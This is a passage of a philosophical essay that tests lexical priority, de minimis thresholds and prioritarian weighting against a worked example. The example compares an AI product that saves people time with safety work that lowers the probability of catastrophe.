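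The table of lost years measures every harm in time, which makes it hard to believe that some losses outweigh any number of smaller ones. Dale Dorsey offers a better reason for such lexical rankings, based on the importance of people's life projects. Losing 40 years usually ends a person's projects, while losing 80 minutes almost never does. But this difference has no obvious boundary, since ten months might be enough to finish a novel but not nearly enough to raise a child.

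Vinding replies that a grave harm can outrank a trivial one without any strong break between neighbours. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Consider a sequence of one stubbed toe, then one, two and three seconds of torture. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torture, and more seconds are always worse than fewer. This refutes the claim that every lexical view needs a strong break somewhere. But a weak break remains between the stubbed toe and the first second of torture, and it would be harder to accept if the sequence moved from one to the other in smaller steps.

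According to Knutsson, Arrhenius finds a weak break between near neighbours implausible, while Rabinowicz isn't worried by it. Their joint chapter leaves open whether to reject the supposed superiority or to accept it without treating it as a radical difference in value. The second option is possible because one harm can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly worse. Under that option, lexical priority wouldn't show that deaths matter vastly more than convenience.

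A third possibility is that the break exists but is vague. Thomas (2022), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, compares the sequence argument to a familiar puzzle about height. In a line of 1,000 people, each a millimetre shorter than the last, heights run from 2.5 metres down to about 1.5 metres. The first person is tall and the last is not, but no single millimetre seems to make the difference. Thomas constructs a sequence argument equivalent to a puzzle of this kind about the word "ecstatic", so vagueness must explain what is wrong with at least some sequence arguments. On one leading theory of vagueness, there is a cut-off, but it does not definitely fall at any particular step.

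For lost life, this would mean that losing 40 years definitely outranks losing an hour, while the status of losing two months might be indeterminate. Mozaffar Qizilbash similarly suggests that serious illness could outrank non-serious illness without any illness outranking a slightly milder one.

Other philosophers make the break gradual. In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) lets statements be true to a degree between 0 and 1. He finds that the sequence argument is valid with several strong forms of transitivity but not with weaker ones, and tentatively notes that nearly all the strong forms seem problematic. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that some steps in Parfit's population sequence lead to a population that is only "almost better" than the one before. Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive, so a chain of such steps doesn't show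 that the last population is better than the first.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin give the most radical response: they reject transitivity. Rachels's sequence starts with a year of agony and doubles the duration at each step while making the pain slightly milder, until it reaches about 33.5 million years of something like a hangnail. To many people, each step seems worse than the one before, but the year of agony seems worse than the millions of years of hangnail. Rachels and Temkin accept all these judgements and conclude that "better than" can form a cycle.

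Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, answers by adding pleasure to each life in the sequence. He adds enough ecstasy to the first life, say three years, to offset its year of agony and make the life neutral overall. He adds the same three years to every later life. The fourth life, with eight years of nearly as severe pain, is then clearly bad. Each life after that seems worse than the one before, so the last one must be bad too. But the first life seems worse than the last, so it must also be bad, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral. The contradiction does not depend on transitivity, only on the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad, which is very hard to deny.

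Rejecting transitivity would also do little to help a team choose between projects. If the ranking goes in a circle, every project in it is worse than some other. Accepting a vague break is a smaller concession, because it leaves ordinary reasoning about better and worse intact and still ranks a death that takes away 40 years of life above a lost hour. But a defender of lexical priority has no definite answer about losses in between.

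Some philosophers distrust the original intuition more than any step in the sequence. Knutsson lists Alastair Norcross and John Broome among those who think our judgements about enormous numbers are unreliable. Parfit replied that we can understand a claim about any number of people without being able to picture them all. The doubt is most serious for numbers like 10^20. Someone who thinks a hundred million people's saved hours can't outweigh one death only has to imagine about the population of a large country.

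### Projects that save both lives and hours

Even if the lexical claim is correct, a ranking of harms doesn't directly give a team a ranking of projects, because AI products and safety work can each prevent both serious and minor harms. AI products can save time and also help doctors diagnose and treat diseases. Safety work that averts a catastrophe would prevent minor losses, such as lost luggage, as well as deaths.

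Suppose the safety project is certain to save 1,000 lives, the number the small cut saves in expectation. It scores (1,000, 0). The product saves 100 million people an hour each, but some of its users are nurses and doctors, who spend the extra time on their patients. If this prevents one death for every 100,000 users, the product scores (1,000, 100,000,000). The two projects save the same number of lives, so the hours break the tie and the product wins. If the product saved even one life more or fewer, the lives alone would decide the ranking, however many hours it saved.

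The lexical ranking removes the need to compare hours with lives, but the team still has to estimate how many lives each project saves. That is the harder estimate, and an expected-value calculation requires it too. Two real projects are very unlikely to save exactly the same number of lives, so in practice the hours don't affect the choice. A company that makes medical AI could accept the lexical claim and still put its product first, because the product also saves lives.

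Rawls's priority of liberty has a similar structure. The course handout *Rawls's Principles of Justice* quotes his rule that a society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty. If lives have lexical priority, a team may likewise give up lives only to save other lives, and it makes that trade-off when it moves engineers from medical AI to catastrophe prevention. The ranking doesn't settle which lives to save. The team could save the greater number, or it could give priority to the young or to people who would die soonest.

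The harms of a catastrophe also have to be sorted into higher and lower levels. A cyberattack that wiped out the savings of a billion people would be a catastrophe because of the size of the losses, even if nobody died. If only deaths are on the higher level, preventing one death matters more than preventing the attack. If losing one's savings is also on the higher level, then a product that protects people from fraud competes directly with safety work. Putting more of a catastrophe's harms on the higher level also puts more of the benefits of ordinary products there.

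Someone could instead rank harms by the size of the event, so that a catastrophe outranks any number of ordinary deaths. The product's medical benefits could then not outweigh the safety project. But a billion deaths in one event would also outrank ten billion deaths spread across the world's hospitals, which is hard to accept if each victim loses the same amount of life. It is more plausible to give this priority only to extinction, because it would end every language and every family line, while some of these could survive any other disaster. A ranking based on those losses would not give that priority to a catastrophe that killed a billion people and left seven billion alive.

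## Lexical priority when outcomes are uncertain

A safety project lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but the catastrophe might never have happened, or it might happen anyway. So someone who is sure that a billion deaths outrank any number of lost hours must still decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths outranks the hours. Philosophers have proposed several rules for extending lexical priority to uncertain outcomes, and all of them give strange answers in some cases.

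### Infinite disutility

The simplest rule keeps the expected-value formula and gives the graver harm a value of minus infinity. A finite value would not work if every lost hour counts the same, because enough lost hours would outweigh it.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, tests this rule on a doctor with three medicines. Any of them would cure a patient who will otherwise die, but each could also trigger a fatal reaction. The chance of that reaction is 1 in 5 for the first medicine, 1 in 100 for the second and 1 in 100 million for the third. The doctor should obviously give the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does leaving the patient to die.

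Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, points out that if every option is infinitely bad, expected utility theory lets the doctor give whichever medicine she likes, though it may seem that she isn't allowed to do anything. The theory permits any option that no other option beats, and tied options don't beat each other. He calls this the permissiveness problem.

The worked example has the same problem. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 10%. Saving the hours leaves it at 10%, and the large cut lowers it to 9.99%. Both projects leave some chance of an infinitely bad outcome, so they tie. A rule meant to put preventing catastrophe first therefore gives the team no reason to make a catastrophe less likely unless the team can eliminate the risk. If a single death already has infinite disutility, a billion deaths are also no worse than one under this rule.

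### Comparing the probability of catastrophe first

Lee-Stronach solves this by giving each outcome a pair of finite numbers instead of using infinity. The first number represents deaths and the second represents lesser harms, as in the ranking used when outcomes are certain. The doctor works out the expected value of each number separately and considers lesser harms only if the expected deaths are equal.

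| Option | Probability of death | Score with infinite disutility | Score with two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |
| First medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

The third medicine now ranks highest, as it should.

A similar rule appears in a recent defence of the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but this gives no method for choosing between two risky policies. The philosophers Martin Peterson and Orri Stefánsson argued that no version could do so coherently if some increase in the risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for a better chance of a good ordinary outcome.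 In 2021, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches replied with a rule under which no such increase is worth accepting, and Bartha and Daniel Steel defended it again in 2023.

Their rule needs a harm threshold, the level of severity above which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. They leave the level open. One utility function, u₁, is −1 for any catastrophic outcome and 0 for any other. A second function, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. For an option A and possible states of the world s,

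EU₁(A) = Σ p(s given A) × u₁(A, s)

EU₂(A) = Σ p(s given A) × u₂(A, s).

Option B is better than option A if EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or if EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A). Since u₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is just the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign. The rule therefore chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and ordinary expected utility only breaks ties. (It differs from maximin, which compares only the worst possible outcomes and ignores how likely they are.)

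Suppose the risk project in the worked example cuts the probability of the catastrophe by only one in a trillion. It then averts a thousandth of a death in expectation, or about 15 days of life, while the other project saves 11,400 person-years. By expected value, the saved hours are worth about 285,000 times as much, but the two-level rule still requires choosing the risk project.

The rule is even harder to accept when the other project saves lives. If the harm threshold is a billion deaths, a million deaths count as an ordinary harm, and the rule ranks a vaccine certain to save a million people below the one-in-a-trillion cut in risk. The scoring in the table of medicines avoids this result because it puts every death on the higher level, but it still ranks the tiny cut above any number of saved hours.

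The hours could count only if the two probabilities of catastrophe were exactly equal, and exact ties are as unlikely here as they were with numbers of lives. Even a small difference in how much electricity the two projects use could change the probability of catastrophe by a tiny amount. Under the rule, that difference would decide the choice, even though both probabilities may round to 10%.

A team could treat two probabilities as tied whenever it can't tell them apart, as anyone using the rule probably would. But 10% may be indistinguishable from 10.1%, and 10.1% from 10.2%, and so on up to 20%, which nobody would confuse with 10%.

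### Giving up continuity

The two-level rule satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity requires that some gamble, with probability p of A and 1 − p of C, is exactly as good as B. In the worked example, A could be saving the hours, B leaving things as they are, and C the catastrophe. By expected value, a product that saved the hours but raised the risk of catastrophe by the break-even 3 in 10 million would be such a gamble. Under the two-level rule no such gamble exists, because any added risk makes the product worse than leaving things as they are.

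Many people agree with the rule about some gambles and would refuse to risk their lives for $10 at any odds. Katie Steele and Stefánsson, whom Smith quotes, reply that these people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, although a car might kill them. If crossing the street is just a gamble with a very small chance of death, these people already accept continuity.

Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule mainly as an accurate description of how people reason when they take precautions, but they also give practical reasons for using it. In some high-stakes decisions, nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough to calculate an expected value, or even to tell whether continuity holds. In others, people might accept some trade-off in principle, but not at any probability they are likely to face. Steel and Bartha add that an approximate rule may lead to better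 decisions than a more accurate one that needs precise probabilities.

This is a reasonable defence of a rule of thumb. The defence works best when one option is clearly more dangerous, because the team can then apply the rule without putting a number on either risk. It is much weaker when people disagree about which option is more dangerous. For example, a safety project that also made AI systems more capable could raise the probability of catastrophe. The team would then have to estimate the risks before applying the rule, which was meant to make those estimates unnecessary.

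### How likely must the graver harm be?

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that anyone who believes in lexical priority must say how likely a grave harm has to be before preventing it outranks every lesser good. He considers three answers: any probability above zero, certainty, and some threshold in between.

Giving priority to avoiding any risk above zero, which Huemer calls zero risk tolerance, would rule out most of ordinary life. In an example from Smith, a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, so under this standard, relieving any number of headaches could not justify the drive. The two-level rule is a form of zero tolerance because any difference in the probability of catastrophe overrides everything else.

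Under maximal risk tolerance, a harm takes priority only if it is certain to occur. This makes the ranking useless because almost nothing is certain. A team could accept a 99.9% chance of catastrophe if its product saved enough hours.

A threshold leads to contradictions when people make more than one decision, although it seems more sensible. Huemer illustrates this with Parfit's view about the best things in life, which include great art. A donor with $20,000 wants to do as much good as possible. A poverty charity would use any amount well. The donor also knows two struggling artists, each of whom will give up art for a job at Walmart unless given $10,000.

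Suppose that producing a masterpiece takes priority over relieving poverty only if its probability is above 10%, and that each artist has a 9% chance of producing one with $10,000. Supporting either artist is then a mistake, whether or not the donor supports the other, because 9% is below the threshold and the charity would do more good with the money. Supporting both is nevertheless better than anything the charity could do, because the chance that at least one of them produces a masterpiece is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is above the threshold.

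A prohibition has the opposite result. Suppose a company must never accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but may accept a smaller chance if the benefits are large enough. It has two AI systems ready to deploy, each with a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and benefits large enough to justify that risk. Judged separately, the rule permits each deployment, whether or not the company deploys the other system. But deploying both creates a risk of about 1.8 in 10,000, which the rule forbids however large the benefits. AI developers' capability thresholds could raise the same difficulty if a company applied them to one model at a time.

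This would not be odd if the two systems interacted. Huemer describes a bomb that an expert can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if she cuts both. Similarly, if one AI system could exploit a weakness in the other, deploying both could be far more dangerous than their separate risks combined. But the two risks in the example are independent, so the verdict depends only on whether the company counts its deployments as one decision or two.

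The company could apply its threshold to the total risk from all its deployments. Huemer objects to this kind of reply with the example of criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to accept more than a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and each conviction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being mistaken. After about 1,000 convictions, the chance that at least one was a mistake passes 1%. After a million, it is almost certain. A limit on total risk would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

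Another question is whose risks to include. If a jury must add the risks that other juries have taken to its own, the standard of proof rises with every trial. If jurors instead count only the risks from their own past verdicts, two people on the same jury may need different amounts of evidence to convict.

A limit on total risk makes more sense for extinction than for trials. A country can survive some wrongful convictions, but humanity can only go extinct once, so a limit on the probability of extinction over a century isn't absurd. But it is unclear how to divide that limit among companies. If one limit covers the whole industry, the first companies to deploy their systems use it up, which encourages companies to rush. If each company has its own limit, 20 companies can together create about 20 times the risk allowed for one.

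The threshold could instead apply to the risk that any one person faces. Huemer imagines a soldier who must not impose more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person. He could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. He could also end it by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent residents. The rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city, since each resident faces only a 10% chance of dying.

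Huemer also considers a rule that forbids only intentional harm. He argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone who intends to harm a person may be unsure whether that person is innocent. The rule would also do little to reduce AI risk, since a company that risks a catastrophe doesn't normally intend one.

Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If the certainty of a death is a reason of weight W, then a probability p of that death is a reason of weight p × W. W can be very large. If losing a year of life counted as much as losing 1,000 years of saved time, the break-even cut in the worked example would fall from about 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 10 billion. But enough saved hours would still outweigh a death, which believers in lexical priority deny.

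### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach and Smith try to keep lexical priority by adding a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk doesn't count. Smith suggests that a headache matters morally only once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. If those precautions can leave a tiny risk of death, the friend with a headache can have the painkillers.

In Lee-Stronach's example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy it, but she believes that pedestrians' lives have lexical priority over passengers' pleasure. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would score −1,000 for safety. If she keeps the old limit, pedestrians become complacent and there is a 45% chance that they will be careless, but this would score only −2. The expected safety score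 is −1 if she raises the limit and −0.9 if she keeps it, so she must keep it, even though raising it has a 99.9% chance of harming nobody.

Lee-Stronach lets her ignore any possibility that is much less likely than another, such as one with odds below 1 to 99. The 0.1% chance is then irrelevant, so raising the limit has a perfect safety score and she should raise it.

This threshold solves the official's problem, but the possibility she now ignores is 500 times as bad as the one she still considers. Catastrophes tend to be unlikely and extremely bad, so this kind of threshold could easily remove them from consideration. A team using the same threshold would treat a 0.5% chance of a billion deaths as zero.

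Lee-Stronach thinks the right threshold depends on the decision, so it won't always be odds of 1 to 99. It is the threshold that would have the best results if people followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the available information and the time they have. Officials who investigated every dubious conspiracy theory, for example, would probably protect the public less well. But he also puts lives first when judging those results, so officials may ignore remote dangers only if doing so is at least as good for saving lives, and convenience can only break ties. For a catastrophe that could kill a billion people, the best threshold might therefore be extremely low.

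A de minimis threshold also has odd results in the worked example, because it applies to the level of a risk rather than to the change in it. If the catastrophe has a probability of 10%, the team can't ignore it, and a one-in-a-trillion cut still outranks the saved hours. If it has a probability of 0.5% and the threshold is 1%, the team ignores it, and even eliminating it counts for nothing. Applying the threshold to the change would let the team ignore the one-in-a-trillion cut. But a million cuts of that size, each too small to count, would add up to the small cut, which saves 1,000 lives in expectation.

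Whether a risk falls below the threshold can also depend on how people describe it. Smith imagines someone choosing a painkiller for a friend at random from a pile of identical pills, a few of which are poisoned. Suppose there are 100 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and the threshold is 2 in 100 million.

| Description of the possible outcomes | Probability of each poisoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
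| All ten poisoned pills as a single outcome | 10 in 100 million | Handing over a pill is wrong |
| A separate outcome for each poisoned pill | 1 in 100 million | Handing over a pill is permitted |
| A separate outcome for every pill in the pile | 1 in 100 million | None, because the rule ignores every outcome |

Grouping equally bad outcomes together doesn't help. If one poisoned pill would kill one person, another two, another three, and so on, the outcomes differ in value and the rule must keep them separate. Each outcome's probability then falls below the threshold, so the rule permits the more dangerous pile and forbids the safer one. Comparing odds, as Lee-Stronach does, at least ensures that the rule never ignores every outcome, because the most likely one always remains. But Smith shows that describing the outcomes in finer detail can still change the verdict.

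Lee-Stronach thinks a moral theory has to specify which description of a risk matters. An official concerned about particular groups, such as children out at weekends, should assess the risk to each group separately. If a risk affects everyone equally, as a nuclear disaster might, she may care only about the total risk. The total also seems right for a global catastrophe. Using it would stop a company from dividing a single danger into a cyberattack, an engineered disease and a dozen other possibilities, each too unlikely to count. This settles how to describe the risks in one decision, but not what to do about two deployments a year apart. Lee-Stronach treats sequences of decisions as a separate problem.

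### Measuring risk by abnormality

Smith keeps the idea of a threshold but applies it to what he calls "normic" risk, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as faulty brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation. A person may therefore ignore the risk of the fatal accident but not the risk of the poisoned pill, even if the two are equally improbable.

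Each outcome has a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal outcomes. The main difference from probability is in how risks combine. For two outcomes X and Y that can't both happen,

probability(X or Y) = probability(X) + probability(Y)

abnormality(X or Y) = the lower of abnormality(X) and abnormality(Y).

Dividing an outcome into parts therefore can't make all the parts more abnormal than the whole. Suppose someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of catching a disease. The average chance of catching it in any one second is only about 1 in 4,500, but infection in that second would need no more explanation than infection in any other, so the visitor can't dismiss the danger one second at a time. Smith also proves that, beyond a certain point, describing the outcomes more finely no longer changes the verdict.

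Smith can also use normic risk to answer the argument about the $10 bill. Death while crossing a quiet street would need a special explanation, unlike death from a deliberate gamble, so someone can cross the street for $10 and still refuse the gamble.

The same rule for combining risks resolves the conflict between the two AI deployments. If a catastrophe caused by each system alone would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so is a catastrophe caused by at least one of them, and the company may deploy both. But if the company deployed 10,000 such systems, each with an independent 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 59%, and the rule would still let the company ignore that risk.

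Smith admits that his rule can allow people to ignore a highly probable outcome, which he finds troubling. He replies that people can set a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and that they don't have to ignore a risk just because the rule allows it. But the company would need to look at the probability to know that its 10,000 deployments called for a stricter threshold.

It is also hard to say what is normal for a new technology. People have enough experience of driving to know that a fatal accident on a short trip needs explaining, but they have no experience with AI systems far more capable than today's. Someone who expects those systems to be safe would look for a special explanation if one caused a catastrophe, while someone who expects them to be dangerous would do so if none did.

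### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that the two-level rule must have one of three faults: it lets tiny differences decide everything, it allows choices that go round in a circle, or it sometimes permits no choice at all.

He begins with harm thresholds. Imagine a government early in the Covid-19 pandemic that regards, say, 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the government is about to decide that the economic benefits of staying open are worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert predicts 10,000. Since there is some chance that the expert is right, no economic benefit, however large, could now justify staying open.

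The threshold would be less arbitrary if the country had exactly 9,999 intensive care beds, because the 10,000th patient would leave one person without a bed. Each patient would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that person. The shortage would be tragic, but it doesn't explain why some economic benefit could justify risking 9,999 patients while none could justify risking 10,000.

If the government makes the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, its preferences become circular. Suppose policy 0 leads to 5,000 patients, which is clearly not a catastrophe. Policy 1 adds one patient and a large economic benefit, so the government should prefer it to policy 0. For the same reason, it should prefer policy 2 to policy 1, and so on up to policy 20,000, which leads to 25,000 patients and is clearly a catastrophe. But no economic benefit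 can justify a catastrophe, so the government should also prefer policy 0 to policy 20,000. The steps are much like those of the sequence argument.

The government might say that for some policies in the middle, it is indeterminate whether one more patient makes the outcome a catastrophe. It would still have to choose between neighbouring policies. If it may choose either, it can still make a series of permitted choices that leads back to the policy it started with. A rule against choosing either would leave it doing nothing, which is also a policy.

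Stefánsson concedes that some harms may not come in degrees. Extinction may be different in kind from near-extinction, and he gives climate tipping points and ecosystem collapse as other possible examples. For such harms, the rule doesn't need an arbitrary number of victims as a threshold. But the probability of extinction does come in degrees, so the trilemma arises again.

His example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the European physics laboratory CERN. Before its test run in 2008, critics such as the German biochemist Otto Rössler feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Stefánsson agrees that CERN was right to go ahead, but he doubts that anyone was entitled to be 100% certain that the critics were wrong. If there was any chance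 that they were right, the two-level rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits.

A de minimis threshold would let CERN ignore such a small chance. But if one more professor agreed with Rössler, the probability might rise from just below the threshold to just above it, and then no benefit could justify the experiment. A vague threshold leads back to circles or paralysis. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government higher national income in exchange for a tiny chance of extinction, then still higher income for a slightly larger chance. If each offer adds one in a billion to the probability, no single offer seems to make a difference, but 100 million of them add 10 percentage points.

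Giving lexical priority only to preventing extinction would mean accepting the certain death of seven billion people out of eight billion if the alternative added one in a trillion to the probability of extinction. Adding a middle priority level for such catastrophes wouldn't help, since preventing extinction would still come first.

Stefánsson finds the problem with probabilities less troubling than the one with patients. The probability problem follows directly from giving extinction absolute priority, so supporters of the rule may accept it. He also allows that the trilemma may be a feature of the precautionary principle itself. If so, the two-level rule could still model the principle accurately. He thinks the rule may lead to better decisions than expected utility theory in many important cases, since people often lack the information and time to estimate every probability.

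The worked example partly supports him. Expected value and the two-level rule both favour the risk project if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than about 3 in 10 million. They disagree only about smaller cuts, which nobody could estimate with any confidence, so a team that used the rule as a shortcut would rarely go wrong by much. But the mistakes are small because the saved hours are worth so little. If the alternative were a vaccine that saved a million people with 40 years left each, the risk project would have a higher expected value only if it cut the probability by more than 1 in 1,000. With a harm threshold of a billion deaths, a team that followed the two-level rule would still choose the large cut, averting 100,000 deaths in expectation instead of saving a million people.

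## Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The extra weight is finite, so a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. Giving grave harms extra weight in this way keeps some of the appeal of lexical priority without letting a one-in-a-trillion risk override every other consideration.

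### A finite weight and an absolute one

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would get the second child special treatment, while moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child more. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, though other considerations could outweigh this. Parfit's general principle is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are".

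Prioritarians use "worse off" to refer to a person's own level of well-being, not to a comparison with other people. Parfit's analogy is that people find it harder to breathe at high altitudes, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Egalitarians, by contrast, think inequality is bad in itself. If a disaster brings the better off down to everyone else's level and helps nobody, egalitarians have to accept that it is good in one respect, while prioritarians see nothing good in it.

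In symbols, prioritarians rank outcomes by

W = Σ g(wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person i, and g is a function that keeps rising but rises more and more slowly (a strictly concave function). Suppose g is the square root and we measure well-being in good years of life. One more year for a person with 25 good years adds √26 − √25, or about 0.099. One more year for a person with 81 adds √82 − √81, or about 0.055. The year therefore counts about 1.8 times as much for the first person.

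The extra year would benefit either person equally. Parfit claims that well-being itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance", which is different from the point economists often make that money does less for the rich than for the poor. The extra weight for the worse off is still finite, and giving the person with 81 good years two more is better than giving the other person one.

Leximin removes this trade-off. It ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and considers the second-worst-off person only to break a tie, then the third, and so on. One extra hour for the person with 25 good years would outrank any number of extra years for the person with 81. Rawls's difference principle requires a society's basic institutions to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, and Parfit treats it as a version of this absolute priority. He asks why, if relative levels don't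 matter, the smallest benefit to the worst off should count for infinitely more than much greater benefits to others.

Leximin can recommend allowing a catastrophe, although it may sound like a rule for preventing one. Suppose the worst-off person alive is a very ill child, and a product would give that child one easier hour. If every victim of a catastrophe would still have had a better life than the child, leximin ranks the hour above saving a billion people.

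### Who is worse off

A catastrophe would cut many lives short, which is a reason to give its victims extra weight. Suppose each victim in the worked example has had 32 good years and would otherwise have reached 72. With the square root, each of them loses √72 − √32, or about 2.83, by dying early, which is 0.071 for each lost year. An extra year for someone who already reaches 72 adds 0.059. A year lost in the catastrophe therefore counts about 1.2 times as much as a year saved for an average user of the product.

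Valuing a life by the square root of the years lived gives extra weight to the youngest victims. A child who dies at 4 instead of 81 loses 77 years, about 4.5 times the 17 years lost by a person who dies at 64. Measured by square roots, the child's loss is 7 times as great.

The weight favours the product if its users are badly off. If they have serious illnesses and will have only 25 good years each, an hour saved for them counts about 1.7 times as much as an hour for someone who reaches 72. (Bostrom also works out a prioritarian version of his calculation for superintelligence, where the people in worst health may have most to gain.)

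Neither effect is large enough to change the result for the large cut, which does 350 times as much good as the saved hours. Giving the users' gains a weight of 2 lowers that ratio to 175, and the small cut still does 1.75 times as much good as the hours. The weight can change the result when the options are closer. If the small cut achieves only a fifth of what the team expects, doubling the weight of the victims' losses raises its value from 0.7 to 1.4 times that of the hours, which makes the risk project the better choice.

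A prioritarian could choose a function that gives much more weight to the worse off. Parfit offers no formula, and says people must judge how much priority is right. But the weight would have to fall with roughly the fifth power of lifetime good years for a year to count about 350 times as much for a person with 25 good years as for a person with 81. Anyone who accepted that weighting would rather give an extra year to one person with 25 good years than to each of 300 people with 81.

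Who counts as worse off also depends on whether we look at people's whole lives or at how they are now. A healthy ten-year-old is well off today but would have a very short life if a catastrophe killed her tomorrow. An 80-year-old in severe pain is badly off today, after a long and perhaps happy life. Giving priority to people whose lives are worse as a whole favours protecting the child, while giving priority to people who are worse off now favours a product that eases the pain.

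Parfit tests this with a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. He supposes the treatment brings so little relief that everyone involved would prefer the holiday. He doesn't find it absurd to relieve the pain first, but he sets this aside as a different view, which gives priority to urgent needs rather than to worse-off people.

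The weight can also favour the present over the future. If later generations will be richer, concern for the worse off is a reason to spend less on protecting the future, unless a catastrophe could make those generations poorer. Climate models show both effects. Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?* describes a model in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on the policy chosen. As the preference for redistribution between generations grew stronger, efforts to limit emissions at first fell, but the effect later changed direction. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) finds that people with very low and very high aversion to inequality should both support immediate action.

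### Prospects and outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian has to decide where to apply the weight. Ex ante prioritarianism applies it to each person's prospects, meaning their expected well-being before anyone knows what will happen. Ex post prioritarianism applies it to the well-being people end up with in each possible outcome, and then averages over the outcomes. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give formulas for both. If outcome s has probability p(s) and gives person i well-being wᵢ(s), they are

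ex ante: Σᵢ g(Σₛ p(s) × wᵢ(s))

ex post: Σₛ p(s) × Σᵢ g(wᵢ(s)).

Two people, Ana and Ben, are enough to show the difference. The scores below use the square root, and the coin is fair.

| Option | Good years | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 50 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Shared gamble | 81 each on heads, 25 each on tails | 14.56 | 14.00 |
| Opposed gamble | 81 for one and 25 for the other, decided by the coin | 14.56 | 14.00 |
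| No gamble | 81 for Ana, 25 for Ben | 14.00 | 14.00 |

Both gambles give each person an expected 53 good years. The ex ante view ranks them above the safe option, but the ex post view ranks them below it, because on that view the years lost by someone who ends up with 25 count for more than the years gained by someone who ends up with 81.

Each view has an awkward result. The ex post view rejects the shared gamble even though it gives both Ana and Ben better prospects, which violates the Pareto principle that an option is better if it is better for everyone. It also treats tossing a coin for the longer life the same as giving it to Ana. The ex ante view values the fair chance, but it gives no extra weight to a person who ends up with 25 years if their prospects were good.

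This choice affects the comparison between safety work and the product. If nobody knows who would die in the catastrophe, and it is fairly unlikely, everyone has nearly normal prospects. The ex ante view therefore gives the future victims almost no extra weight. People who are already seriously ill have poor prospects, so they get extra weight on either view. With the earlier assumptions about victims and users, the risk project is worth roughly this many times as much as the saved hours:

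| Comparison | No extra weight | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cut, average users | 350 | 350 | 420 |
| Large cut, seriously ill users | 350 | 210 | 250 |
| Small cut, average users | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Small cut, seriously ill users | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The ex ante view therefore favours safety work less than the ex post view does, although the risk project comes out ahead in every row.

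### Deaths that come together

Both versions give the shared and opposed gambles the same score, although only the shared gamble can leave both Ana and Ben with short lives. The extra weight depends on how badly off each person is, so the number of other victims makes no difference. A billion deaths in one catastrophe therefore count as much as a billion separate deaths, as long as the victims and their risks are otherwise alike.

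Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't give extinction special status either. Parfit compares outcomes that contain the same people, which leaves open how to count people who would never be born. If only living people count, and the victims lose similar amounts, killing all eight billion is about one-seventh worse than killing seven billion.

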